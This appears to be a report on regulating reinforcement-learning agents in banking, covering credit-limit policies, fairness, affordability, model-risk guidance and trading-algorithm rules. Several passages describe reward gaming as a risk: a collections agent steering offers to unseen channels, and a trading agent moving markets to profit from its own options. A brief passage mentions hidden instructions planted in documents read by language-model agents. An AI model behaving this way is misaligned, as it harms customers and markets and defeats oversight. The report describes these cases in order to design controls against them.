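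A lender can also give a borrower reasons taken from the wrong model. Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues used SHAP, a common method that divides a prediction among its inputs, and found that recent balances and payments mattered most to their forecasts of borrowing. But the simulator makes those forecasts, while the agent chooses by comparing action values. If raising a limit now is worth 11 and waiting a quarter is worth 12, the agent will wait, even if the customer is very unlikely to default. Giving "high risk of default" as the reason would then be untrue. To find the real reason, the lender has to change the customer's data one item at a time and rerun the policy.

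Article 22 may still apply even if an employee signs each decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA is an outside agency, but the same reasoning could apply to an agent whose recommendations staff nearly always follow. Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues want a human analyst to share in the final judgement, and under both EU and British law the analyst's part would have to be more than a formality.

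### Discrimination law after the 2026 changes

Lenders discriminate directly when they treat someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. A practice has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but adversely affects a protected group, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) explains. Disparate impact is the more likely problem with a trained policy, since an agent can find profitable patterns that correlate with race even if no one gives it data on race.

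American regulators have largely stopped policing disparate impact in lending. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give it less priority. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, then removed it from the regulation, effective 21 July 2026. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026), the agency reasoned that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics, and that these words do not refer to an action's effects. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) calls this the agency's first such position in nearly 50 years, and notes that it adopted the rule as proposed although most of the about 64,500 comments opposed it.

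A bank would be unwise to drop its own checks. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading. Borrowers generally have five years to sue under ECOA, so a court could judge a 2026 credit-limit decision in 2031, under a different regulation. Mortgage lenders also face the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in 2015. Direct discrimination remains illegal, including the deliberate use of a postcode as a stand-in for race.

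EU and British law still cover indirect discrimination, their nearest equivalent to disparate impact. A lender can defend a practice that disadvantages a protected group by showing that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The new directive also bans discrimination by nationality or place of residence against people living legally in the EU. According to its recitals (the explanatory text before the articles), the EU intended the ban to protect people who already hold credit as well as applicants, although lenders may offer different terms for objective reasons.

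### Why a fairness check on one date can mislead

A common check is to compare how often a lender approves people from different groups. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), by Lydia Liu, Sarah Dean and colleagues, shows why equal approval rates can still harm the group they are meant to help. In the paper's model, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it. If repaying adds 75 points and defaulting subtracts 150, a borrower with a 70% chance of repaying can expect to gain 0.7 × 75 − 0.3 × 150 = 7.5 points, but one with a 60% chance can expect to lose 15.

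Suppose a lender equalises approval rates by lending to more people in the disadvantaged group, and most of the extra borrowers have a 60% chance of repaying. A check on the day of approval finds no gap in approval rates, but the group's average credit score later falls. Liu, Dean and colleagues prove that common fairness rules can raise a group's scores, leave them unchanged or lower them, sometimes in cases where lending purely for profit would not lower them.

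D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) ran a similar model over many rounds in *Fairness Is Not Static*. One simulated lender maximised profit. Another also had to approve, in each group, the same share of the applicants who would repay. The second lender sometimes used a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group, and the gap in credit scores between the groups grew wider than under the first. But the disadvantaged group also received more loans in total, so whether it was worse off depends on how much those loans were worth to people whose scores later fell. Neither lender used reinforcement learning, and both results depend on assumptions about how borrowing affects scores.

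The same simulation showed that two groups' approval rates can be equal in every round but unequal overall. In the next table's example, a lender approves 80% of good applicants from both groups in the first year and 40% from both in the second.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good applicants, year 1 | 900 | 100 |
| Good applicants, year 2 | 100 | 900 |
| Approvals over both years | 760 (76%) | 440 (44%) |

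The lender passes the check each year, but most applicants from group B applied in years when the lender was strict. An agent that tightens its lending in a downturn could produce this pattern if one group tends to need credit then.

When a bank reviews credit limits repeatedly, a check that compares customers in the same state can miss unfairness in the past decisions that put them there. Suppose two customers each owe €400, but earlier decisions gave one a limit of €2,000 and the other €1,000. The first is using 20% of her limit and the second 40%, so the check doesn't compare them. A policy can treat everyone at 40% alike and still carry forward an unfair difference between the original limits.

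A bank should therefore also follow fixed groups of customers for several years, including those who close their accounts, and compare their total credit, interest paid and arrears. It can compare any gap between groups with the gap among customers left under the old rule to see how much comes from the agent. American card issuers generally may not collect data on race for this purpose, so they have to estimate it from names and addresses, which adds error. In the EU, the AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Freezing the policy reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the policy's past decisions still affect each customer's next state.

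### Lending only what a borrower can afford

An agent's reward measures whether a loan is profitable for the bank, not whether the customer can afford it. Under Regulation Z, an American card issuer must consider a customer's ability to make the minimum payments before it opens an account or raises any limit, whoever suggested the increase. It must look at her income or assets and her existing obligations. The regulation's safe harbor for estimating the payments is to assume that she uses the whole limit from the first day.

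The customer in the earlier example might have her limit raised to $1,500, and her predicted balance would be $450. If the minimum payment is 1% of the balance plus monthly interest of 3%, she would owe $18 a month on the predicted balance but $60 on the full limit. If she has $50 left each month after her other bills, she can afford the $18 payment but not the $60 one. The Rappi reward uses the predicted balance, so an American lender would need a separate check based on the full limit.

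The new EU directive sets a stricter test. Lenders may provide credit only if their assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet her obligations, and they must make that assessment in her interest. The assessment must use information about her income and expenses, not her credit history alone. The Rappi agent observes neither income nor expenses. Rappi is outside the EU, but an EU bank that copied this design would have to assess affordability first and let the agent choose only among customers who pass.

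The directive bars lenders from using health data and information from social networks, and any other data they use must be necessary and proportionate. Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues tested whether data from Rappi's app, such as favourite product types and the number of registered addresses, improved their forecasts. A standard accuracy score for predicting the type of balance rose only from 0.65 to 0.66 when they added the app data. For customers with larger debts, the typical error was $209 with the app data and $192 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They left the app data out, which would also make it easier for a bank to show that it used only what it needed.

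The directive requires lenders to reassess a customer using updated information before any "significant" increase, but Article 18 gives no percentage. The agent tends to make many small changes, which can add up to a large increase without triggering a new assessment. If a bank treats only increases above 25% as significant, for example, three successive increases of 10% would raise the limit by 33% with no reassessment. The bank should measure each increase from the limit at the last full assessment, and have software block the agent when the total reaches the threshold.

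European lenders also can't let an agent raise limits automatically. In the text adopted by the Council of the EU, Article 17 bans granting credit without the consumer's prior request and explicit agreement. The article doesn't mention card limits, but recital 51 lists a lender's unilateral increase in a card limit among the practices to prohibit. The recital still allows lenders to offer credit to existing customers. The agent must therefore offer an increase instead of raising the limit itself, and the simulator has to predict who will ask for one. People who are short of money may be especially likely to ask, in which case data from past automatic increases would make the offers look safer than they are.

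Article 18 also prevents a lender from cancelling an agreement, or changing it to the consumer's disadvantage, because the lender's own assessment was faulty, unless the consumer knowingly withheld or falsified information. A lender that discovers an error in its agent may therefore have to honour the credit it agreed to. If the contract allows it, the lender can suspend further borrowing for an objective reason, such as a significant rise in the risk that the consumer can't repay, but a software fault alone doesn't justify suspension.

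In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority's lending rules require lenders to reassess a customer's creditworthiness before significantly raising a credit limit. Card issuers must not raise the limits of customers at risk of financial difficulty. The Consumer Duty also requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm. That duty would make it hard for a bank to defend an agent that profits by moving customers who pay their balances in full into lasting debt, even if each limit increase passed its affordability check.

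### Forbearance in collections

Affordability still matters after a customer falls behind on payments. EU consumers have a right to reasonable forbearance before a lender begins enforcement, according to Skadden's *EU and UK Drive Consumer Loan Reforms To Boost Protection* (2025). Forbearance means easing the loan's terms, for example with a payment holiday, a longer term, a lower rate or partial forgiveness. Lenders should consider the customer's circumstances, including what she needs to live on. British rules also require forbearance for customers in arrears.

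An agent that chooses only among letters, calls and legal action can't meet this duty. The bank has to add forbearance to the agent's actions and block enforcement until someone has properly considered forbearance. According to recital 79, a lender needn't keep repeating an offer if the customer doesn't respond within a reasonable time. If enforcement brings in more cash than a payment holiday, an agent rewarded for cash collected could still learn to send the offer through a channel the customer rarely checks, so that she doesn't respond and the bank can enforce. The bank can guard against this by requiring attempts through several channels and tracking the response rate separately from the reward.

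### Experimenting on borrowers

Exploration gives a bank information it can use for years, but the customers it experiments on may bear the cost. Suppose a lender normally quotes 6% on a five-year loan of €10,000, but quotes 9% to 200 borrowers chosen at random from 10,000. If all 200 accepted, each would pay about €855 more in interest, or about €171,000 in total. The directive requires the lender to tell borrowers when an offer is personalised through automated processing of their data, but this wouldn't tell them that they were part of an experiment.

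The lender could instead explore by offering random discounts from its ordinary rate. Nobody would pay more than usual, and the lender would bear the cost of learning. But it would learn only how customers respond to lower rates.

For credit limits, the Turkish trial described earlier is a better model than random increases for everyone, because it varied only when approved customers got their increases. It covered 45,307 credit lines, according to the study's title. In the EU, a similar trial would have to randomise offers rather than increases. Customers who need the credit still lose something by waiting, so the delay should be no longer than the bank needs to measure the effect.

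The hardest case is lending to people a bank would normally refuse. Lenders learn only from the loans they make, so exploration sometimes improved results in the credit-scoring simulation by Kiatsupaibul and colleagues, but real borrowers can end up in debt. Under the EU directive, a lender couldn't approve someone whose assessment showed she was unlikely to repay, even if the lender would learn something useful from the loan. It could approve someone with little credit history whose income and expenses showed she could afford a small loan.

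A lender could also protect participants by waiving late fees or agreeing not to report a default to credit agencies. This would reduce the harm, but people may repay differently when default has milder consequences, so the results might not apply to ordinary loans.

Some algorithms explore most where their estimates are least certain. The estimate for a group with a tenth as many past borrowers as another has a standard error about three times as large, so such an algorithm could experiment disproportionately on recent immigrants or other groups the bank has seldom served. The bank can avoid this by selecting customers at random, with the same probability for everyone eligible. It should also cap how many experiments any one customer enters.

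In collections, a bank can reasonably randomise the wording of a reminder or the choice between two affordable repayment plans. It should not test how much a customer would pay under pressure by withholding forbearance she needs.

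## Meeting supervisors' rules for models and trading algorithms

Bank supervisors have long treated models as a source of risk, and securities regulators have separate rules for software that trades. Both sets of rules work best when someone has decided in advance how the software should behave. They only partly fit a trained policy, and in the United States it is unclear which supervisory document applies to one.

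### The American guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three federal agencies that supervise American banks replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. The agencies are the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Banks call the new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), SR 26-2. They call the 2011 guidance SR 11-7.

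Under the guidance, validation starts with a model's conceptual soundness, meaning its design, assumptions and data. For a credit limit agent, that would include the reward, the simulator and the records used to fit it. The agencies accept that the theory behind some models is hard to assess, and suggest comparing those models with others instead. For the agent, a solver or a simple lending rule would serve as the comparison.

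Validators should also compare a model's outputs with what later happened. This is easy for a model that predicts defaults. If it predicts that 500 of 10,000 customers will default and 620 do, the prediction was too low. But a policy's output is an action, and nobody learns which action was correct for each customer.

The validator can still test the action values behind the choices. Suppose the agent estimated that its limit increases would earn €40 each on average, and they earned €28. Some of that shortfall is normal, because the agent picks the action with the highest estimate, and the highest estimate tends to be too high. A comparison with customers left under the old rule gives better evidence.

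After release, the bank should monitor whether the model still works as its customers, products and markets change. The agencies also want "effective challenge", which is criticism from objective experts with enough knowledge, independence and influence to get a model changed. A validator who can't delay a release has too little influence.

Validation normally comes before a model's first use. A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validating it if the bank tells the relevant people about the model's limitations and considers controls such as restricting its use. The agencies set no fixed interval for repeating validation.

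Supervisors expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but it may also be relevant to smaller banks with many complex models. For example, it could matter to a small card lender that lets an agent set every customer's credit limit.

The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. But the agencies can still act against illegal, unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The guidance's voluntary status would therefore do little to protect a bank that lost heavily on an untested agent.

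### Whether a trained policy is "agentic"

The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance, calling both "novel and rapidly evolving". The principles still apply to other AI. The guidance doesn't define "agentic", so a bank has to decide whether the word covers reinforcement learning agents.

A bank also has to decide whether the policy is a "model". The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates". Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the complexity requirement is new and that the definition no longer mentions "mathematical" theories.

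A Q-learning agent clearly fits this definition, because it estimates the value of each action and picks the action with the highest value. An actor-critic agent is harder to classify. After release, the bank needs only the network that chooses actions, which turns a customer's state into a probability for each action. Those probabilities are numbers, but they don't estimate anything about the customer. It would be strange if only one of two agents with the same job counted as a model, so a bank should probably treat the whole system, including its training, as the model.

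Freezing the policy doesn't take it outside the definition of a model either. The agencies exclude deterministic rule-based software only if it has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A frozen policy may always give the same answer to the same inputs, but the exclusion doesn't cover it because it comes from statistical learning.

On a narrow reading, agentic AI means systems built on language models that plan their own steps and use other software. The guidance would then still cover a trained credit limit policy. The agencies excluded agentic AI because it is novel and rapidly evolving, which supports the narrow reading. If anything that acts by itself were agentic, the guidance would also exclude trading software that is neither novel nor rapidly evolving. Q-learning is decades old, JPMorgan was testing LOXM on client orders in 2017, and banks also use formulas such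 as Almgren-Chriss to schedule trades automatically.

On a broad reading, agentic AI is any AI that can act without a person approving each action. The guidance would then not cover an execution agent or a policy that changes limits automatically. The OCC (2026) gives this reading some support in a later framework for its examiners, which includes the example of a simple rules-based "agent" with authority to start transactions. This suggests that an agent doesn't have to use a language model.

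| System | Case for applying the guidance | Case for excluding it |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen credit limit policy that advises staff | It estimates the value of each action, and people decide | Weak, unless staff approve nearly everything |
| Execution agent that places orders every second | It does the work of older trading models with a different method | It acts with no approval of single orders |
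| Language-model agent that handles payments | Very weak | It is both generative and agentic |

The narrow reading is better for trained policies because it explains why the agencies thought an exclusion necessary. But the choice matters less than it seems, because the agencies still expect a bank to use its own risk management and governance to choose suitable controls for anything outside the guidance. To be ready for either reading, a bank can validate the policy as a model, add the limits and stop controls needed for a system that acts, and record its reasoning in its list of models.

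### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC published the framework as *Super Intelligence* (2026) on 4 November 2026. Following an executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for everything that American law previously called artificial intelligence, so the term can cover even a simple policy for setting credit limits.

The OCC says its framework is "more applicable" to generative and agentic systems, while the April principles apply to other AI. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes it as aimed at advanced generative and autonomous systems rather than traditional models. A trained policy at a national bank should therefore come under one document or the other. The OCC was the first federal bank regulator to issue such a framework, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), so the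 Federal Reserve and the FDIC had no equivalent then.

The OCC bases the strength of controls on the harm a system could do, not its technical sophistication. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors that examiners may consider: the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of its data, how well the bank can explain the system, and where the system came from. These factors place a system in one of four tiers, with tier 1 the most critical, but there is no compulsory scoring formula.

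Under this approach, the same policy can change tier without retraining. A network that advises staff on credit limits might belong in a middle tier. If the bank then lets it change limits by itself, its autonomy rises and its mistakes become harder to reverse, so it moves towards tier 1. A bank that releases an agent in stages should therefore reassess the risk at each stage, even if the software hasn't changed.

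Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains the OCC's distinction between a person "in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, and a person "on the loop", who watches and can intervene. An execution agent that acts every second can only have a person on the loop. Examiners may ask whether that person has the information, authority and practical ability to step in.

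Steptoe also reports that a single validation may not be enough for systems whose outputs vary or whose behaviour changes after an update. The outputs of a frozen policy vary if it makes some choices at random, but a validator can reproduce every decision if the bank stores the random number behind each choice along with the policy version and the inputs. Systems that a supplier updates without notice are much harder to check.

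The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners were already asking many of these questions. In June 2026, Reuters reported that they were asking about guardrails, human oversight and "kill switches" (*US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, carried by CNA). By October, they were also asking how banks track agents' decisions and stop agents from exceeding their authority, Reuters reported (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, carried by Khaleej Times, 2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources.

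In April the agencies promised a public request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI, including agentic AI (OCC's *Model Risk Management*, 2026). In July the consultancy CRA still described the request as planned (*Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI*, 2026), and there is no sign that the agencies had issued it by the end of November. A separate FDIC request mentions agentic AI but concerns examinations of banks' information technology (FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*).

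Opinion is divided on the federal agencies' decision to leave agentic AI out of their guidance. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools they can use. State attorneys general want Congress to do the opposite of what the agencies did, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. State bank supervisors published their own framework for examiners in September. A one-sentence definition of "agentic" would clarify the rules for a trained policy more than another general framework would.

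### Britain, Canada and Singapore

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has a firmer statement on model risk, SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024 and covers banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes it as a live expectation with "enforcement bite". The blogger quintona, in *Agent Risk Management*, lists its five principles as identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce risk.

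SS1/23 fits a trained policy better than the American guidance does. It defines a model by its "output", which can be qualitative, so a decision to raise a credit limit counts just as a predicted default rate does. It also does not exclude generative or agentic AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members discussed how to apply it even to the prompts that instruct a language model.

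The wider scope makes validation more of a burden. Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) quotes a passage in which firms told the Bank that traditional validation "wouldn't be sustainable" as agentic systems multiply. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around results. Yet Breeden and Woods, two deputy governors of the Bank, told the Chancellor that most of the firms saw no need so far for detailed rules specific to AI. That preference is understandable, but it leaves each firm to decide how much validation is enough.

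Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, published the final version of guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027. Its definition of a model includes machine learning and refers to a model's "results", so a Canadian bank can't leave a trained policy off its list of models by arguing that the policy takes actions instead of producing estimates.

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that cover AI agents as well as ordinary machine learning. Financial firms would judge how much each use of AI matters by its impact, its complexity and their reliance on it. A bank with the same execution agent in New York, London, Toronto and Singapore would do best to prepare one set of evidence that meets the strictest of the local standards, because the agent has the same weaknesses in every office.

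### Rules for trading algorithms

Securities rules are more specific, and they apply regardless of how the bank produced the algorithm. In the EU, algorithmic trading means trading in which software decides details such as an order's timing, price or size with little or no human involvement. An execution agent fits that definition. The main requirements are in MiFID II, the EU's law on financial markets, and in a technical standard called RTS 6.

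Before releasing or substantially updating an algorithm, a firm must test it in an environment separate from live trading. The tests must show that it does not behave in unintended ways, that it obeys the exchange's rules, and that it keeps working in stressed markets. A person chosen by senior management must authorise the release. At first, the firm must limit the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the number of exchanges it uses, and the number and value of its orders.

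Once the algorithm is live, the firm must ensure that every order stays within limits on price, value and volume, and cap the number of messages it sends to an exchange. Alerts must appear within five seconds of a problem. If an agent sends one order a second and each can be worth up to €200,000, it could send another €1 million of orders before anybody receives an alert. The firm must be able to cancel all its unfilled orders immediately. Each year, its risk managers must review its trading systems and write a validation report for senior management to approve.

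Britain kept RTS 6 in its own law when it left the EU. In a 2018 statement on algorithmic trading, the PRA also said that banks should keep an inventory of their algorithms and the risk controls on each.

The American market access rule is narrower. It applies to brokers, including the broking arms of banks, and was the basis of the case against Knight Capital. A broker must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and reject those that break price or size limits or look like duplicates. It must keep direct control of these checks and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they meet the rule. The rule focuses on the checks around an algorithm and has no detailed programme for testing the algorithm itself.

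### The file for one execution agent

Suppose a bank wants to release an agent that handles clients' orders in 300 European and American shares. The agent chooses one of eight actions every second, and the bank measures its results against the arrival price. The policy stays frozen between quarterly retrainings. A validator might ask for the following file.

| Document or test | Contents | Main source | Sign-off |
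|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of purpose | Permitted shares, order sizes and clients; a ban on trading for the bank's own account | US guidance | Head of electronic trading |
| Model validation | Reward, simulated price impact against the impact of past orders, results of ten training runs, comparison with Almgren-Chriss | US guidance | Independent validator |
| Behaviour tests | Market stress, spoofing, missing prices, unusually large orders | RTS 6 | Validator and compliance |
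| Connection test | Orders and cancellations work correctly on each exchange | RTS 6 | Technology |
| Limits | Caps on price, value, volume and messages, plus credit and capital limits | RTS 6 and the market access rule | Risk management |
| Release record | Exact policy version, date, changes since the last version, initial limits | RTS 6 | Person chosen by senior management |
| Stop test | Time taken to cancel every order and hand the client's order to a trader | RTS 6 | Risk management |
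| Annual review | Live results, breaches, alerts and every change during the year | RTS 6 and the market access rule | Senior management; chief executive for the American controls |

The sign-offs in the last column are partly the bank's choice, but the person who trained the agent should not provide any of them. The model validation and the behaviour tests should also cover the same version of the policy. If one team validates models and another approves trading algorithms, they could easily examine different versions.

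Several of these requirements are hard to apply to a learned policy. A bank can show that an algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways only if it has written down what it intended. With the Almgren-Chriss formula, the intended behaviour is a schedule, and a tester can check that the right number of shares remains at each moment. For a trained agent, the only record of what the bank intended is the reward, which may have gaps, so the bank needs a separate list of expected behaviour. For example, the agent might have to keep its trading below 10% of market volume in any five minutes and finish 99% of orders by the deadline. Testers can check both without understanding the network.

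Each retrained policy is a new version, so under RTS 6 the bank should treat it as a substantial update. If the full set of tests takes five weeks, quarterly retraining requires 20 weeks of testing a year. Monthly retraining would require 60, which one team can't do. RTS 6 doesn't ban continuous learning, but it is hard to see how a bank that retrains daily could test each version properly before release.

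Checks for repetition can also stop legitimate orders. RTS 6 requires a control that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a person turns it back on. An agent that buys 100 shares 300 times in a morning may be working correctly, but it could trigger this control, and its orders could resemble the duplicates that American brokers must reject. A better check adds up the small orders and compares the total with the client's original order. If the client wanted 30,000 shares, the check would allow all 300 purchases and block any more.

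The annual stress test under RTS 6 checks whether the computers can cope with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the past six months. Passing it doesn't show that the agent makes sensible choices in such a market, where it may meet states that never appeared in training. The validator should therefore examine the agent's orders during the test as well as the system's speed.

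American rules also require the people mainly responsible for designing a trading algorithm to register as securities traders. A learned policy's individual choices come from training rather than from a designer, so the closest equivalents are the people who write the reward, build the simulator and choose which trained version to release. In many banks those would be three different people, and it would be sensible to register all of them.

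### What supervisors know about actual use

The best British figures come from a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in November 2024. Fully autonomous decisions featured in 2% of AI uses, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. Overall, 55% of uses involved some automated decision-making, and 24% of those, or about 13% of all uses, were semi-autonomous.

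A survey of uses gives little indication of how many decisions each system makes. An execution agent that places millions of orders counts as one use, as does a tool that sorts a few hundred emails. The published categories also don't separate reinforcement learning from other methods, so even a precise count of autonomous systems wouldn't show how many reinforcement learning policies British banks run.

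The figures are also old. Firms had until 31 July 2026 to answer a new survey (Berchem, 2026, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*), but no results appear to be available yet. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 81% of the firms surveyed worldwide were adopting AI, a category that again includes everything from chatbots to trading.

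Language-model agents seem to be spreading faster than trained policies. CIO Dive cites a June report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed AI agents and 93% of those gave them some autonomy, or about 58% of all firms surveyed. This is compatible with the Bank's 2%, because the 58% is a share of firms and the 2% is a share of AI uses. A firm with one autonomous agent and 200 other AI tools would count towards the 58%, but only one of its 201 uses would count towards the 2%.

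Language-model agents bring some risks that a trained policy lacks. An attacker can hide instructions in a document that the model reads, and a supplier can change the model without the bank noticing. An execution agent that receives only prices and volumes is not exposed to hidden instructions, although other traders can still mislead it with false orders. If a language model can start a trained execution agent, the bank has to limit which orders the model may pass on, because the execution agent will carry out a mistaken order just as it would a correct one.

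### Agents that profit from market stress

In an April 2025 report on AI, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, warned about autonomous trading models. They might learn that periods of stress give them more chances to profit, and then act to make such periods more likely. The committee did not report a case of this happening. The simulated bubble and crash that Goldstein described to central bankers make the possibility easier to believe, but give little indication of how likely it is.

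An agent can profit from moving the market with its own trades. Suppose it holds options that gain €4 million for every 1% fall in the market. It sells shares quickly, which costs €1 million and pushes the market down by 0.5%. The options gain €2 million, so the agent ends €1 million ahead and learns to do it again, even though every order could be within its limits. An execution agent rewarded only on the price of a client's order has no such position to benefit from, which is a good reason to keep executing client orders separate from managing the bank's positions.

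In a simulator, a bank can remove much of this incentive with the paired runs used earlier to measure price impact. It values the options at the prices from the run without the agent's orders, so the agent earns nothing from a fall it caused. In this example, the agent would lose the €1 million. The bank can't do the same in live trading, because it can't observe what the market would have done without the agent.

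A supervisor who examines only one bank also can't see how its agent's trades would combine with those of other banks. Several agents, each too small to move the market alone, might sell at the same signal because their developers trained them on similar data. To test for this, a supervisor could give the same simulated crash to every large bank's agent and add up the orders, which no bank could do by itself. The Bank of England's AI forum was due to report in 2026 on market contagion, trading and reliance on a few suppliers, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026).
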